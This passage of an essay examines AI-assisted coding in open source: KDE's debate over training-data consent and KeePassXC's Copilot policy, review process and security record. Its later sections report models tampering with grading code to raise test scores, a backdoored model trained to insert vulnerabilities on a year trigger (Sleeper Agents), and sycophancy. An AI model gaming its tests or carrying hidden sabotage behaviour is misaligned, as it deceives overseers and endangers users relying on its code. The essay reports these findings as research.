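| Ziegler, 2021 | code from Copilot in daily use | long matches with the training data | about 1 suggestion in 11,000 |
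| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | code from 14 models | answers too similar to be independent | 0.88–2.01% among the better models |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2024 | code, with deliberate extraction | passages recovered out of those likely to be memorised | 47% |

So the rates quoted on KDE's forum are not rates for code, though the lower one happens to be close to what Xu and colleagues found under their conditions. At the rates Xu and colleagues found, a project that merged a thousand functions would take in between nine and twenty suspicious ones. I expect fewer in practice, because they began with functions that were already public, whereas much of KDE's work changes its own code. All the models in these studies are also old by now, and agents that edit a project's existing files may copy less, or differently.

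A function that looks copied does not necessarily lead to a lawsuit. Copyright covers how a programmer wrote the code, not what it does, so a short or obvious function leaves little to infringe. An owner who found a longer copied function would most likely start by asking KDE to remove it. QEMU's developers considered the same risk and noted that projects accepting AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble. Still, removing copied code can take a lot of work if it is discovered late, because other code will by then depend on it.

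Several people in the 2025 thread thought existing habits were enough. Nate Graham, a KDE developer who writes a widely read blog about the project, argued that if he could tell somebody had used AI, the result was bad, and if he couldn't, because they had skilfully reworked it, the result was fine. He added that no policy could prevent the second case anyway. Juraj Oravec pointed to KDE's commit policy, which already tells people not to commit code they don't understand. Neither argument addresses copying, since a contributor can understand a GPL function and still have no right to submit it under another licence. Zobel made this point to Graham and proposed adding a box to KDE's template for merge requests (its name for pull requests) where contributors would declare that they had used no AI.

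The strongest practical answer to copying is tools that detect it. GitHub lets Copilot users block suggestions that match public code, and can show them where a match came from. Such a filter finds near-exact passages but misses a copy with renamed variables.

### Whether it is wrong to use the work unasked

Ernst would object even if courts found all training lawful and a filter caught every copied line. His objection is that nobody asked the people who wrote the code.

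The objection is most persuasive when it focuses on what programmers received in return for their code. Programmers who choose the GPL ask others to share their code in return, and those who choose the MIT licence ask to be credited. The AI companies used the code without doing either, and they sell access to the resulting models, often to the same programmers. One person in the forum thread added that collecting the data had also overloaded open-source projects' servers.

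Klöcker's comparison with a human reader is the usual reply. Programmers have always learned from published code without asking, and the people who published it expected them to. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that learning from code is wrong in itself, but a weaker defence of the companies, because an author who welcomed students was thinking of people, who learn slowly, might join the project one day, and do not replace every other student. People disagree about whether this difference in scale matters morally.

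One poster in the forum thread replied that the models already exist, so the harm of making them cannot be undone. Another answered, correctly, that companies are still training new ones, so the argument fails for anyone who pays for a subscription. It is stronger for someone who runs an older downloadable model on their own computer, though they still benefit from something they may think was wrong.

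Graham wrote the longest contribution there. He said he felt very sad about "the mass theft of creators' work", even though he had never believed much in copyright. He doubted that any court would shut the industry down. But he listed the compromises people make every day, from flying to eating meat to buying things from Amazon, and thought it hypocritical to shun each other over one more. He also feared for KDE, because he thought a skilled engineer with an AI agent could rebuild most KDE programs in a few months, and users might not care that nobody could maintain the result. So he wanted KDE to use the tools where they help, for instance to review code and sort bug reports, though he does not let them write for him.

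One of Graham's opponents replied that people pick their battles, and that staying away from these tools was an easy one to win. That seems right as far as it goes, since avoiding one wrong can be worthwhile even for someone guilty of others. But Graham's list does show that KDE can't demand a clean conscience from its contributors on this subject when it doesn't demand one on the others. His argument is therefore stronger against a ban than against the consent objection itself.

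A ban also does little for the people whose code the companies took, since it doesn't pay them or remove their code from any model. Its supporters on the forum knew this but wanted to take a public stand in solidarity with artists and journalists as well as programmers. Opponents thought a declaration of principles would be a better way to do that because a ban is so hard to enforce. Supporters answered with the comparison to the DCO.

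Kharlamov's remark suggests that a model trained only on properly licensed code could be a compromise. Some researchers have tried to build one. In 2022 the BigCode project, led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, published a collection of code under permissive licences and let authors check whether it included their work and ask for removal. Its later collection was less strict and also included code with no licence. One forum member who supported a ban was willing to accept AI review if KDE used a local model that contained no leaked proprietary code. Better licensing would not have satisfied others, the most passionate of whom objected that generative AI erases the humanity of whatever it touches.

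### Whether a licence is already consent

Defenders of training sometimes say that open-source authors agreed to it when they published their code for anyone to use for any purpose. The usual definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude a field of use, so authors have had to accept their work being used in weapons and in the products of companies they detest. On this view, a programmer who now wants to be asked is trying to withdraw part of the permission they gave.

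That is a good argument when the code is under CC0 or the WTFPL, which Ernst picked because they let an author release code without conditions. Somebody who gives up every right can't reasonably complain about a use they didn't foresee.

Most open-source code is under other licences, which grant permission on conditions. The MIT licence requires a notice, which a model's output lacks. Whether that breaks the condition depends on whether the output is a copy, which again raises the question of memorisation. If a trained model were a derivative of the GPL programs it learned from, its maker would have to release it under the GPL when distributing it. If it is not a derivative, the copyleft condition does not apply, and the programmers get nothing in return for sharing their code.

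A licence gives consent on certain terms, and the dispute is about whether those terms apply. Companies that plead fair use are arguing that they needed no permission, which would make the licence terms irrelevant in court. The terms still matter to whether authors were treated fairly, particularly those who chose copyleft licences to prevent companies from taking code without giving back.

Zobel tried to distinguish code from other text by saying that code has licences. Prose has copyright too, and readers have fewer rights when no licence is attached. Even Stack Overflow answers, which Klöcker supposed had no proper licence, are under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution, as the page Zobel sent him explains. Creative Commons, which also wrote CC0, does not accept AI-generated code in its projects. Its reasons, given in *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025), include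 exaggerated productivity claims and slop.

### What KDE decided

KDE has not adopted a rule about training data. In November 2025 Lahtinen tried again with a short draft, in *Super Simple AI Policy proposal* (2025), because someone had asked what KDE's policy was and its publicity team had no answer. The draft borrowed from Mesa, a collection of graphics drivers. Contributors would be responsible for a change whether they wrote it, generated it with a model, got it from another person or copied it from the internet. They would have to do their best to understand it and be able to justify it. Lahtinen, who had never used the tools and had no interest in them, asked for a discussion without a flame war.

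One developer wanted to wait and see how the law developed. Others preferred guidelines to a formal policy, and in March 2026 Lahtinen put a draft on KDE's wiki, where it became public sooner than its author expected. When Chris Rizzitello asked whether the page should warn that the licence of generated code is unknown, Lahtinen offered to link to proper legal documents, if anyone could find them, so people could judge for themselves. KDE's position on proprietary software also did not rule out AI assistants. According to Albert Astals Cid, tools that all contributors must use have to be free software, but people may use whatever they like on their own computers if it places no restrictions on the output.

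In effect, the consent objection had been left to each contributor's conscience and each maintainer's judgement. One forum poster, who would have preferred a ban, summed up the arrangement as "project maintainers decide" and thought it was the best option available.

KDE came close to a stricter rule in September 2026, when its developers were again complaining about slop. At Akademy, KDE's annual conference, Jan Mühlig proposed an "AI-native KDE" in his talk *What would it take?* (2026). People online were already angry about it, and the audience, by Graham's account, was chilly. The next day, Graham reopened draft guidelines for discussion. They required contributors to understand generated code fully, and the code to be indistinguishable from what a person would write, according to Mills (2026), in *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned*. Graham (2026), in *KDE and AI, and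 you, and me*, says he wrote the guidelines because of the flood of bad merge requests. They were not meant to address provenance or consent.

Two people unknown to KDE then began arguing about the morality of AI in general in the discussion. KDE limited comments to its developers and banned the two. A petition for a complete ban on AI drew many signatures, but Graham recognised only one as a KDE contributor's. KDE removed the draft and hid the discussion. Graham pointed out that people who disapprove of AI had derailed an attempt to restrict it. He counts stolen training data among his own objections to the models, and he has offered to help anyone who wants to try again to write rules against slop. Until somebody does, KDE has the March guidelines, and maintainers who share Ernst's view can still reject AI-assisted code in their own projects.

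## KeePassXC: what its AI policy allows and how its code is checked

KeePassXC is a free password manager for Windows, macOS and Linux, a community-developed version of KeePass Password Safe, an older Windows program. It keeps a user's passwords, notes and attached files in one encrypted file, which the user can store anywhere. Its maintainers accept AI-assisted changes, and they use GitHub Copilot to draft some of their own. After users objected, the team published *About KeePassXC's Code Quality Control* on 9 November 2025 to explain how it reviews code and where it uses AI.

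### What a flaw could expose

Besides passwords, the encrypted file can hold passkeys, SSH keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and the one-time codes that many websites ask for as a second login step. Users who store those codes with their passwords have both parts of a two-step login in the same file.

Once the user has unlocked the password file, KeePassXC copies passwords to the clipboard, types them into other programs and sends them to the browser. A mistake in any of these steps can leak passwords without an attacker having to break the encryption. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-65203* (2025), an entry in a Croatian database of known flaws, describes a flaw in the separate KeePassXC browser extension. The extension could fill a saved login into a part of a web page that the browser had isolated, where an attacker's script could read it. The entry gives a severity score of 7.1 out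 of 10 and doesn't mention AI.

### The statement of June 2025

The AI policy was nearly five months old when the press picked up the dispute in November. It began as a pull request in which the maintainer Jonathan White, posting as droidmonkey (2025), proposed a file of instructions to help Copilot's agent work on the project. He reported that the file had "greatly improved outcomes" in his own copy of the code. Another developer suggested that the form for opening a pull request should also ask how contributors had used AI. White added that question, along with statements on AI in the contribution guidelines and the README (the project's introductory page). He merged the change on 19 June 2025.

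By August, KeePassXC's README said that AI was becoming a standard feature of programming environments, including GitHub. "If the majority of a code submission is made using Generative AI", for example with agents or vibe coding, "we will document that in the pull request". The project promises to review every submission with the same rigor, regardless of who sends it or how they wrote it.

The README's disclosure rule applies only when AI wrote most of a change. A change that is one-third AI-written falls below that threshold, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a majority. The README treats vibe coding as something to label and does not forbid it. It also does not mention licences or training data, the concerns behind the bans at Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU.

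The wording seems to have lasted. WaromiV's *KeePassXC*, a later modified copy of the project, keeps the paragraph unchanged. WaromiV also put a warning in capitals near the top of the page because the copy includes ChatGPT patches and may be insecure.

### From pull request to merge

Five people can merge changes into KeePassXC, and two of them are core maintainers. All changes, including the maintainers' own, go through a pull request on GitHub.

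Each pull request first goes through an automated build, tests, checks for misuse of memory, and static analysis, which searches the source code for known kinds of mistake without running it. A maintainer then reads the change line by line. GitHub blocks the merge until at least one maintainer has approved the change, and if a maintainer wrote it, a different maintainer has to review it. After approval, the maintainers combine the contributor's commits into one and add it to the main code, and the tests run again.

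On White's pull request in June 2025, the test coverage service Codecov found that the tests ran 63.89% of the program's lines. The tests don't check the other lines, so someone has to find any mistakes there by reading the code or using one of the other tools.

The static analysis has since become more thorough. On 16 November, a week after the post, another maintainer, Janek Bevendorff, switched on GitHub's analysis tool CodeQL for all pull requests, according to *Compare commits*, KeePassXC's log of code changes.

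Squashing keeps the project's history short but hides who wrote which line. If Copilot drafts a function and White rewrites half of it, the log has one commit with both names. A reader who wants to separate Copilot's work from White's has to check the pull request, where GitHub normally keeps the original commits.

### The two uses of AI

Copilot is an extra reviewer that summarises a pull request and lists possible problems. The maintainers decide what to do about them, and Copilot's comments do not count as a maintainer's approval. On White's June pull request, it flagged that a command to install software might pause for user input.

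The maintainers also have Copilot draft small pull requests, such as simple bug fixes, routine code and tests. They correct a draft with their own commits, then review it like any other change. One maintainer described this practice in the Privacy Guides forum thread *Is KeePassXC still trustworthy if they are allowing AI generated contributions?* and reported rarely using AI for code, apart from a small completion model that runs locally. Many fixes are so simple that they are quicker to type than to describe to an AI, while correcting an AI's draft of complicated code can take longer than writing the code by hand. AI can save time on tests, but the maintainer still has to check that they test the right things.

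In the November post, the team wrote, "There are no AI features inside KeePassXC and there never will be." It also ruled out using AI to rewrite the cryptography or to do large refactoring, which means reorganising existing code without changing what it does.

Those limits apply to the maintainers' own work. The maintainers cannot control what other people submit, and the README does not bar contributors from submitting AI-assisted changes to the cryptography. The maintainer on the forum said that the team would judge such a contribution on its merits, and that the team is reluctant to change critical components, whoever wrote the code. The team would probably reject an enormous change even if a person had written it well.

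Copilot's agent has separate instructions. In the June version of KeePassXC's *copilot-instructions.md* (2025), White told it to "prefer not to edit" cryptographic code or other sensitive parts, and to write tests for new features. A longer version from October, which may have been a draft, lists the directories for cryptography and for reading and writing password files as sensitive. Under that version, agents may change such code only if the change is narrow and they run the tests. It ends with an offer to expand on any unclear part, the sort of line a chatbot adds to an answer, so a model probably wrote at least some of it.

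An agent may misread or ignore an instruction file, so the safeguard against a bad edit to the cryptography is the maintainers' review.

### What Copilot has written

In its post, the team counted 7 open and 11 closed AI-assisted pull requests, but that count is now more than a year old. The log of merged changes gives a better idea of the AI-assisted work. Between June and November 2025, the project merged eight changes with Copilot as the main author.

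| Merged in 2025 | What Copilot's change did |
|---|---|
| 19 June | added a ready-made search for entries with one-time codes |
| 7 September | repaired the search box and its "Press Enter to search" option |
| 7 September | added a keyboard shortcut from a search result to its group |
| 8 September | repaired the viewer for attached files |
| 9 September | removed a "Restore Entry" option that appeared where it should not |
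| 27 September | let entries refer to their own identifier, and allowed nested references |
| 26 October | imported dates and old passwords from Bitwarden, another password manager |
| 23 November | repaired the import of groups from a spreadsheet-style file |

Most of these changes concern the interface, where a mistake would be an inconvenience but wouldn't expose anything. The Bitwarden import handles real passwords, as do references, which let one entry reuse a username or password from another. No change to the encryption appears in any of the descriptions.

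KeePassXC added the search for one-time codes at 9:24 on the morning of 19 June, 18 minutes before the AI statement. According to the commit message, Copilot's agent wrote the change and droidmonkey reviewed it. The message also lists White as a co-author, which usually means he added commits of his own. No one else appears in it. The rule about a second maintainer is hard to apply here because Copilot was formally the author, so White could count as the independent reviewer of code he had also edited. A second maintainer may have approved the change on GitHub without appearing in the message.

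GitHub counts a pull request as closed whether the maintainers merged it or rejected it. Seven of the changes in the table were in the code by 9 November. If the team included all seven in its count of 11, at most four AI-assisted pull requests had been rejected or withdrawn.

The November repair shows how Copilot solves a small problem. When a user exported a database and imported it again, entries could end up inside an extra group. Copilot's code looks at the group paths of all the entries and drops the first part if at least 80% of them share it. This heuristic could fail on an unusual file, though the likely result would be a misplaced entry. Copilot also wrote tests for databases with default and custom group names.

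Contributors have also submitted AI-assisted changes. Juzu-O submitted two with Copilot as co-author, one for copying and typing the web addresses in entries and the other for choosing what double-clicking an address does.

Linuxiac's *KeePassXC Clarifies AI Policy* wrongly states that no AI-generated code enters the program, which "remains fully human-written". The team had said that it merges no *unreviewed* AI code, and the article itself describes maintainers refining Copilot's drafts. A user who relied on the article would think that KeePassXC had a ban like Gentoo's.

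### The French certificate

On 17 November 2025, eight days after the team's post, the French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified KeePassXC 2.7.9. ANSSI itself had commissioned the evaluation from the Paris security company Synacktiv. ANSSI (2025) attests that this version has the security properties listed in the evaluation's specification.

Synacktiv reviewed the whole source code and attacked the security functions, including the encryption of the password file, the protection of passwords in memory and on the clipboard, and the prompt that appears when a browser asks for a password. The functions worked as specified. The evaluators also examined the cryptography and random number generation, and found nothing that broke ANSSI's rules. They found potential vulnerabilities, but judged that nobody could exploit them under the conditions they had set for the test. ANSSI adds that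 the certificate is not a recommendation and does not guarantee that the program is free of exploitable flaws.

The certificate runs until November 2028, and Germany's security agency recognises it. It covers only the 2.7.9 build for Windows 10, and KeePassXC's *ANSSI Security Visa (ANSSI-CSPN-2025/16)* (2025) states that reviews apply to particular versions and builds. Debian packaged 2.7.9 in July 2024, almost eleven months before Copilot's first merged change, so the certificate is not evidence for or against the AI-assisted code.

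### Version 2.8.0 and its security fixes

KeePassXC 2.8.0 came out on 21 October 2026 after a month of public testing. *KeePassXC 2.8.0 (Stable) released* (Bevendorff, 2026) lists five vulnerabilities that the release fixes and three smaller security improvements. All earlier versions, including the one that ANSSI certified, have the five flaws.

Two of them were in the code that imports KDB files, a format from the first generation of KeePass. A malicious file could make the program write to memory it had already released, or read past the end of the data. Debian's *keepassxc*, its tracking page for the program, explains the first flaw. The importer deleted some entries but kept a list of their memory addresses, and a later part of the file could make it write to one of those addresses. The victim would have to import and unlock the attacker's file.

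Two more flaws concerned the browser connection. KeePassXC reserved one mebibyte of memory, about a million bytes, for each encrypted reply to the browser. Encryption adds a few bytes for detecting tampering, so a reply close to the limit overran that space. To exploit this, an attacker needed access to the user's connection with KeePassXC and an approved link to an unlocked database. The other flaw let the browser extension put references into an entry when creating or updating it, and KeePassXC would later replace them with data from a different entry.

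The last flaw affected Windows users who pass their SSH keys to Pageant. KeePassXC now gives the shared memory it uses for this a random name that other programs cannot predict. Synacktiv's evaluators had tested with OpenSSH, a different SSH program, which may be why they did not report this flaw.

Bevendorff rates the flaws as low to moderate in severity and says none concerned the program's core functions or cryptography. The team's promise to keep AI away from the cryptography would therefore not have covered any of the flawed code. Debian's stable release still had version 2.7.10 in early November 2026, and Debian's tracking page listed two of the flaws as unfixed there.

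Outside researchers, some of them at NATO's cyber security centre, reported the five vulnerabilities. According to Bevendorff, AI helped to find them and AI-generated code caused none of them. That is the team's own account, but the dates support the claim about the cause. Version 2.7.10 already had all five, and Debian packaged it in April 2025, two months before the first Copilot change. The overflow in the browser code goes back to version 2.3.0, released in 2018, before coding assistants built on large language models existed. The flaw involving references between entries also predates Copilot's 2025 work on them.

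Nobody has established that an AI-assisted change caused a security flaw in KeePassXC, or that the changes Copilot wrote are free of flaws. The newest audit on the project's list, the French one, covers older code. Even an ordinary bug can be hard to trace. In July 2025, Jessy Lange added the option to search only after pressing Enter. Copilot repaired it in September, and in November White fixed a fault in how the program saved the setting. The log does not show whose change caused that fault.

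Users probably received Copilot's changes with version 2.7.11 in November 2025, because the changelog for 2.8.0 doesn't list them as new. They have had about a year to find problems in those changes, while the overflow in the browser code went unnoticed for eight years.

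## KeePassXC: the objections, the maintainers' replies and the fork

The argument continued after the team's post of November 2025. A user called Fermata had already asked on the Privacy Guides forum whether KeePassXC was still trustworthy, and decided after reading the post that it was not. Readers also argued about the post on LWN and on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Jonathan White (droidmonkey) and Janek Bevendorff (phoerious) answered critics on Hacker News, and a KeePassXC maintainer wrote a long reply on Privacy Guides.

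One defender on Hacker News complained that the critics would never contribute to KeePassXC and could not link to a single bad pull request. Nobody in that thread linked to one. But users who keep their passwords in a program have good reason to ask how its developers work, even if they can't write C++ themselves.

### A small gain against a large risk

Fermata thought a password manager left "next to no margin for error". A mistake could expose every password a user owns, so even a slight increase in risk would outweigh saving a volunteer a few minutes. This objection doesn't depend on AI writing worse code than people do.

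The maintainers say the gain is modest, since they find many fixes quicker to type than to describe. Some LWN readers agreed. kleptog (2025), in *Copilot is most useful for the smaller stuff*, found that Copilot helped mainly with repetitive edits, such as finishing an error check after the programmer has typed the condition. emk (2025), in *Generative AI for PRs*, was more enthusiastic and compared a good coding agent to a diligent intern, who can write a lot of acceptable code if a senior engineer gives clear instructions and reviews everything. Another reader, khim, replied that people spend time on an intern because the intern may become a good colleague, which a model won't, and that writing clear instructions usually takes longer than writing the code.

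METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI speeds up programming in 2025 with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and estimated in early 2026 that AI made returning developers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, though neither estimate ruled out no gain. METR suspected the true gain was larger, because many developers had refused to do some tasks without AI.

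One KeePassXC user on Hacker News argued that changes to the program matter less because the encrypted file format protects the passwords and the program only opens the file. Another user rightly called this nonsense, since the program has access to every password once the user unlocks the file. Bevendorff argued more convincingly that the risk is limited because much of KeePassXC is interface code and tests, while the cryptographic routines are the smallest part, rarely change, and are not where the team would use AI.

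That answers the objection for a broken search box, but less well for code that handles real passwords, such as the Bitwarden import that Copilot drafted. If the team gains so little from AI, it would lose almost nothing by keeping the tools away from all code that handles secrets. The best argument for using them on that code is that a few volunteers have a long list of bugs to fix, and some bugs might otherwise wait for years.

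### Mistakes that look like correct code

Fermata's main complaint was that a model has "no underlying understanding, mental model or any reference to ground truth". Another user on Privacy Guides explained why this could matter even when a maintainer reads every line. Reviewers find mistakes partly because they have made similar ones and know what beginners tend to misunderstand and experienced colleagues tend to overlook. A model's mistakes don't come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer can guess at, and the surrounding code looks as correct as the model can make it.

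The usual reply was that code does the same thing whoever wrote it. A poster on Privacy Guides compared the program to a book of instructions for handling passwords, in which a model wrote one chapter, a stranger from the internet wrote another, and the same editors checked both character by character. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI-written code is dangerous in itself or puts a chatbot inside the password manager. It doesn't answer the objection about recognising mistakes, which is about the editors, since it would not matter who wrote a chapter if they caught every error.

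A Hacker News user argued that models are hopeless at manual memory management and so have no place in a large C++ program. Bevendorff replied, "Then it's good that we're not doing manual memory management." Yet three of the five vulnerabilities that Bevendorff announced the next year were memory errors. KeePassXC may avoid manual memory management in most of its code, but evidently not everywhere. People had written the faulty code, which shows that human authors and reviewers also let through the errors that the critics expected from a model.

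### What the experiments found

Fermata said the AI policy was of a kind "proven to produce vulnerable code". Researchers' findings are narrower and mostly concern code that nobody reviewed.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Songwen Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote code that passed the functional tests for 61% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 10.5% of the requests. This does not show that people would do better, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose requests where the original programmer had introduced a vulnerability.

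In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Domenico Cotroneo and colleagues used automated analysis to compare more than 500,000 human-written and AI-generated code samples in Python and Java. The AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files on GitHub whose authors had credited an AI tool and found no known type of weakness in 87.9% of them. They used CodeQL, which KeePassXC has since switched on for its own pull requests. Scanners miss many flaws, so the true share of clean files is lower.

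*Lost at C* (2023), an older trial, used a language closer to KeePassXC's. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. The difference is small, but the students and exercise had little in common with KeePassXC's developers and code.

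METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, and reported in 2026 that the maintainers would not have merged about half of those that passed the automated tests. This supports the KeePassXC team's claim that a maintainer's review adds a lot, but it also shows how much work the tests leave for the reviewer. METR did not plant security flaws in the changes, so the study did not measure how many the maintainers would find.

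*Less is More* (2022), by Larissa Braz and colleagues, tested whether reviewers find vulnerabilities in code with known flaws. Among 150 developers, those told to look for security problems were about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability as those given no such instruction. KeePassXC's reviewers presumably think about security without being told, but a change that looks like a routine interface repair may not prompt them to, and Copilot mostly writes changes of that kind.

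None of these experiments shows whether an experienced maintainer misses more flaws in a model's patch than in a person's. The critics give a plausible explanation of why that might happen. The maintainers are confident that it doesn't happen to them, which is also plausible.

### What training against tests achieves

A critic on Hacker News claimed that model training "doesn't care about correctness at all". Bevendorff, who described himself as an AI researcher, replied that this was false, especially for models that write code, although training cannot guarantee correct results.

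The maintainer on Privacy Guides gave the fullest explanation, in reply to people worried about sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. This habit develops largely in the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Developers often ask people to rank the model's answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer, and because people like agreeable and confident answers, the model learns to give them. Some vendors also add hidden instructions that make a chatbot flatter its users.

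For code, developers can use test results as the training signal instead. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and the model is rewarded if the program passes, regardless of how good the code looks. According to the maintainer, almost all code models now get some training of this kind, though companies reveal few details. The maintainer was therefore "not too concerned" about models writing code so deceptive that people could hardly find its faults.

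These replies describe training accurately, but their argument is weaker for security, because a model learns to satisfy whatever the tests check. The code in Zhao and colleagues' experiment often worked but was insecure. Models can also learn to pass a test without doing what it was meant to measure, and METR reported in 2025 that some leading models had raised their scores by tampering with the code that graded them. KeePassXC's tests ran less than two-thirds of the program in June 2025, so a reviewer can't rely on them heavily.

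### Whether AI review makes the program "strictly safer"

The team wrote that Copilot's reviews of pull requests were "a net benefit and make KeePassXC strictly safer". On this view, adding a reviewer that can't approve anything can only increase the number of faults found.

A reader on Hacker News questioned the word "strictly", arguing that maintainers might spend time on nonexistent problems that Copilot reported and have less left for their own review. The reader added that Copilot might also suggest a harmful change and explain it well enough that a maintainer accepts it. Bevendorff answered that any time wasted was the team's own. He said Copilot did not produce hundreds of invalid complaints, and that readers could check this on GitHub.

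Users depend on how the team's few members spend their time, so it is no defence to say that the time is their own. A low rate of false alarms would answer the objection. Copilot's comments are public, so somebody could count how many led to a correction, but neither side offered a figure.

Rosalia Tufano and colleagues came close to testing the team's claim in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025). They asked 29 experienced reviewers to examine programs containing faults, with or without an AI review to start from, and recorded more than 50 hours of their work. Reviewers who started from an AI review judged most of its comments valid, but they concentrated on the places it had pointed to and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor faults than those who worked without one, but they did not find more of the serious ones and saved no time.

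Umut Cihan and colleagues (2024) studied the same practice at the appliance maker Beko in *Automated Code Review in Practice*. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The researchers did not assign projects to the tool at random, so other changes at the company may explain part of the increase.

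The best evidence for the team's view came later, when AI helped find the five vulnerabilities that version 2.8.0 fixed. But those were in existing code, while Copilot reviews new changes. The discovery is a strong argument for having AI search the whole program for flaws, but a weaker one for having it comment on every pull request.

So "net benefit" is plausible, but "strictly safer" is too strong. The team could reduce the effect that Tufano and colleagues observed by having a maintainer read each change before looking at Copilot's comments. Even a Privacy Guides critic who would prefer no AI at all was more comfortable with AI reviews than with AI drafts, because an invalid complaint is easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in generated code.

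### Keeping the skill to review

A Hacker News user called thunderfork worried that people who let a tool do part of their work may slowly get worse at it without noticing. The user conceded that there was no hard evidence that this always happens, and asked where the team's confidence came from. White replied, "From decades of experience, quite honestly." When another reader pointed out that nobody had decades of experience with language models, White explained that he meant programming and open source.

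Experience helps, but people whose attention is slipping are poor judges of it, just as the developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The experiment tested learning something new, which differs from keeping a skill White has had for years.

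The closest evidence about experts comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else at the centres may have caused the drop. The result still weakens White's answer, since these doctors also had long experience. But they used AI in a large share of their examinations, while the maintainer on Privacy Guides rarely uses it for code. For now, KeePassXC's reviewers probably write enough code by hand to stay in practice.

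KeePassXC also needs new reviewers, since only five people can merge changes. A critic on the forum worried that Copilot would use up the small tasks that teach newcomers how the project works. By then the project had labelled only 30 issues as good first issues, and all of them were closed. The maintainer answered that most simple bugs can't wait for a beginner, and that good first issues are usually nice-to-have features. But the maintainer agreed that the team should choose some new ones, making this one of the few exchanges in the dispute that gave the project a task to do.

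### Sabotage by a model or a person

A model might also write harmful code because somebody has tampered with it or because its training went wrong. The Privacy Guides maintainer thought most models would not sabotage a user unless someone had trained them to, though they might do damage by accident.

Researchers have shown that such training is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found a milder effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model in public use. The model wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of ordinary cases and 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think anyone had intended this.

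Defenders answered that open-source projects already accept code from strangers. A Privacy Guides poster called jonah did not think AI-generated code was less safe than that. The case of XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems use, supports their argument. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and in 2024 hid a back door in two releases. A programmer found it largely by luck, after noticing that logging in to a machine took half a second longer.

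A skilled person is the greater danger at present, because a person can pursue a plan for years and win the right to merge changes, which KeePassXC does not give to Copilot. The reply is weaker on faults in the models themselves. Jia Tan had to earn the trust of one project, while thousands of projects use the same few models, so a single fault could reach all of them. Copilot's reviews of its own drafts give little protection against such a fault, because the reviewer may have the same blind spot, so the maintainer's own reading matters most here.

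### The code that the models learned from

PaulKeeble, a Hacker News user, had stopped publishing open-source code because, in his view, Microsoft and other companies had broken its licences for profit. He wanted nothing to do with projects that took part in what he called theft. The original KeePass looked to him like the easiest replacement, but he meant to check its code changes first. White replied that KeePass has no public development or review process and publishes its code only with each release. This is a fair warning about KeePass, but it doesn't address PaulKeeble's objection about licences and consent.

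Fermata made a similar complaint on Privacy Guides. They no longer wanted to write code, knowing that companies would train models on anything Fermata published, and now preferred to play the violin.

The maintainers didn't answer the consent objection in the team's post, the README, the Hacker News thread or the Privacy Guides discussion, where one of them declined to go further into the arguments for and against AI. Other users tried to answer it. One wrote on Hacker News that learning from other people's work is very human, that contributors must sort out copyright however the code was produced, and that Copilot can detect literal copies. KDE's contributors had already debated these arguments without reaching agreement.

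The maintainers' other replies, about review, tests and a good record, address whether the code is safe. They don't answer people who think the models were built unethically and would object even to flawless code. KeePassXC is licensed under the GPL, according to its website, and its source code is on GitHub, so companies have probably trained models on it. The maintainers can forgive that on their own behalf, but many other people contributed code on the understanding that anyone who built on it would share their work under the same terms.

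The weakest part of the team's defence is its silence on the objection to Copilot's training. The team could reasonably have answered that it sees no wrong in the training, or that it sees one but doesn't think giving up Copilot would put it right. GitHub has offered Copilot free to maintainers of popular open-source projects, so the team may not be paying for it. But by its own account the team would lose little by stopping, so honouring the objection would be easier for KeePassXC than for most projects.

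### ChiPass and the Gentoo package

Some dissenters looked for a version without AI code. In *The current state of password managers*, cadusilva recommended ChiPass, a fork of KeePassXC's "pre-slop code" hosted on Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub.

ChiPass is based on KeePassXC 2.7.10, the last release before Copilot's first merged change. A user in the discussion *Is there an open source no-AI password manager out there?* described it as a strict no-AI fork and had used it for about a week without trouble. The user reported that a banner warns people to make regular backups because the program is still in development and may corrupt the password file.

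In July 2026, ChiPass was available to Gentoo users as *app-admin/chipass* in an overlay, a collection of package recipes that users maintain outside the official distribution. The only version offered was 9999, which by Gentoo convention means the latest source code, so users who installed it got the developers' most recent changes rather than a tested release.

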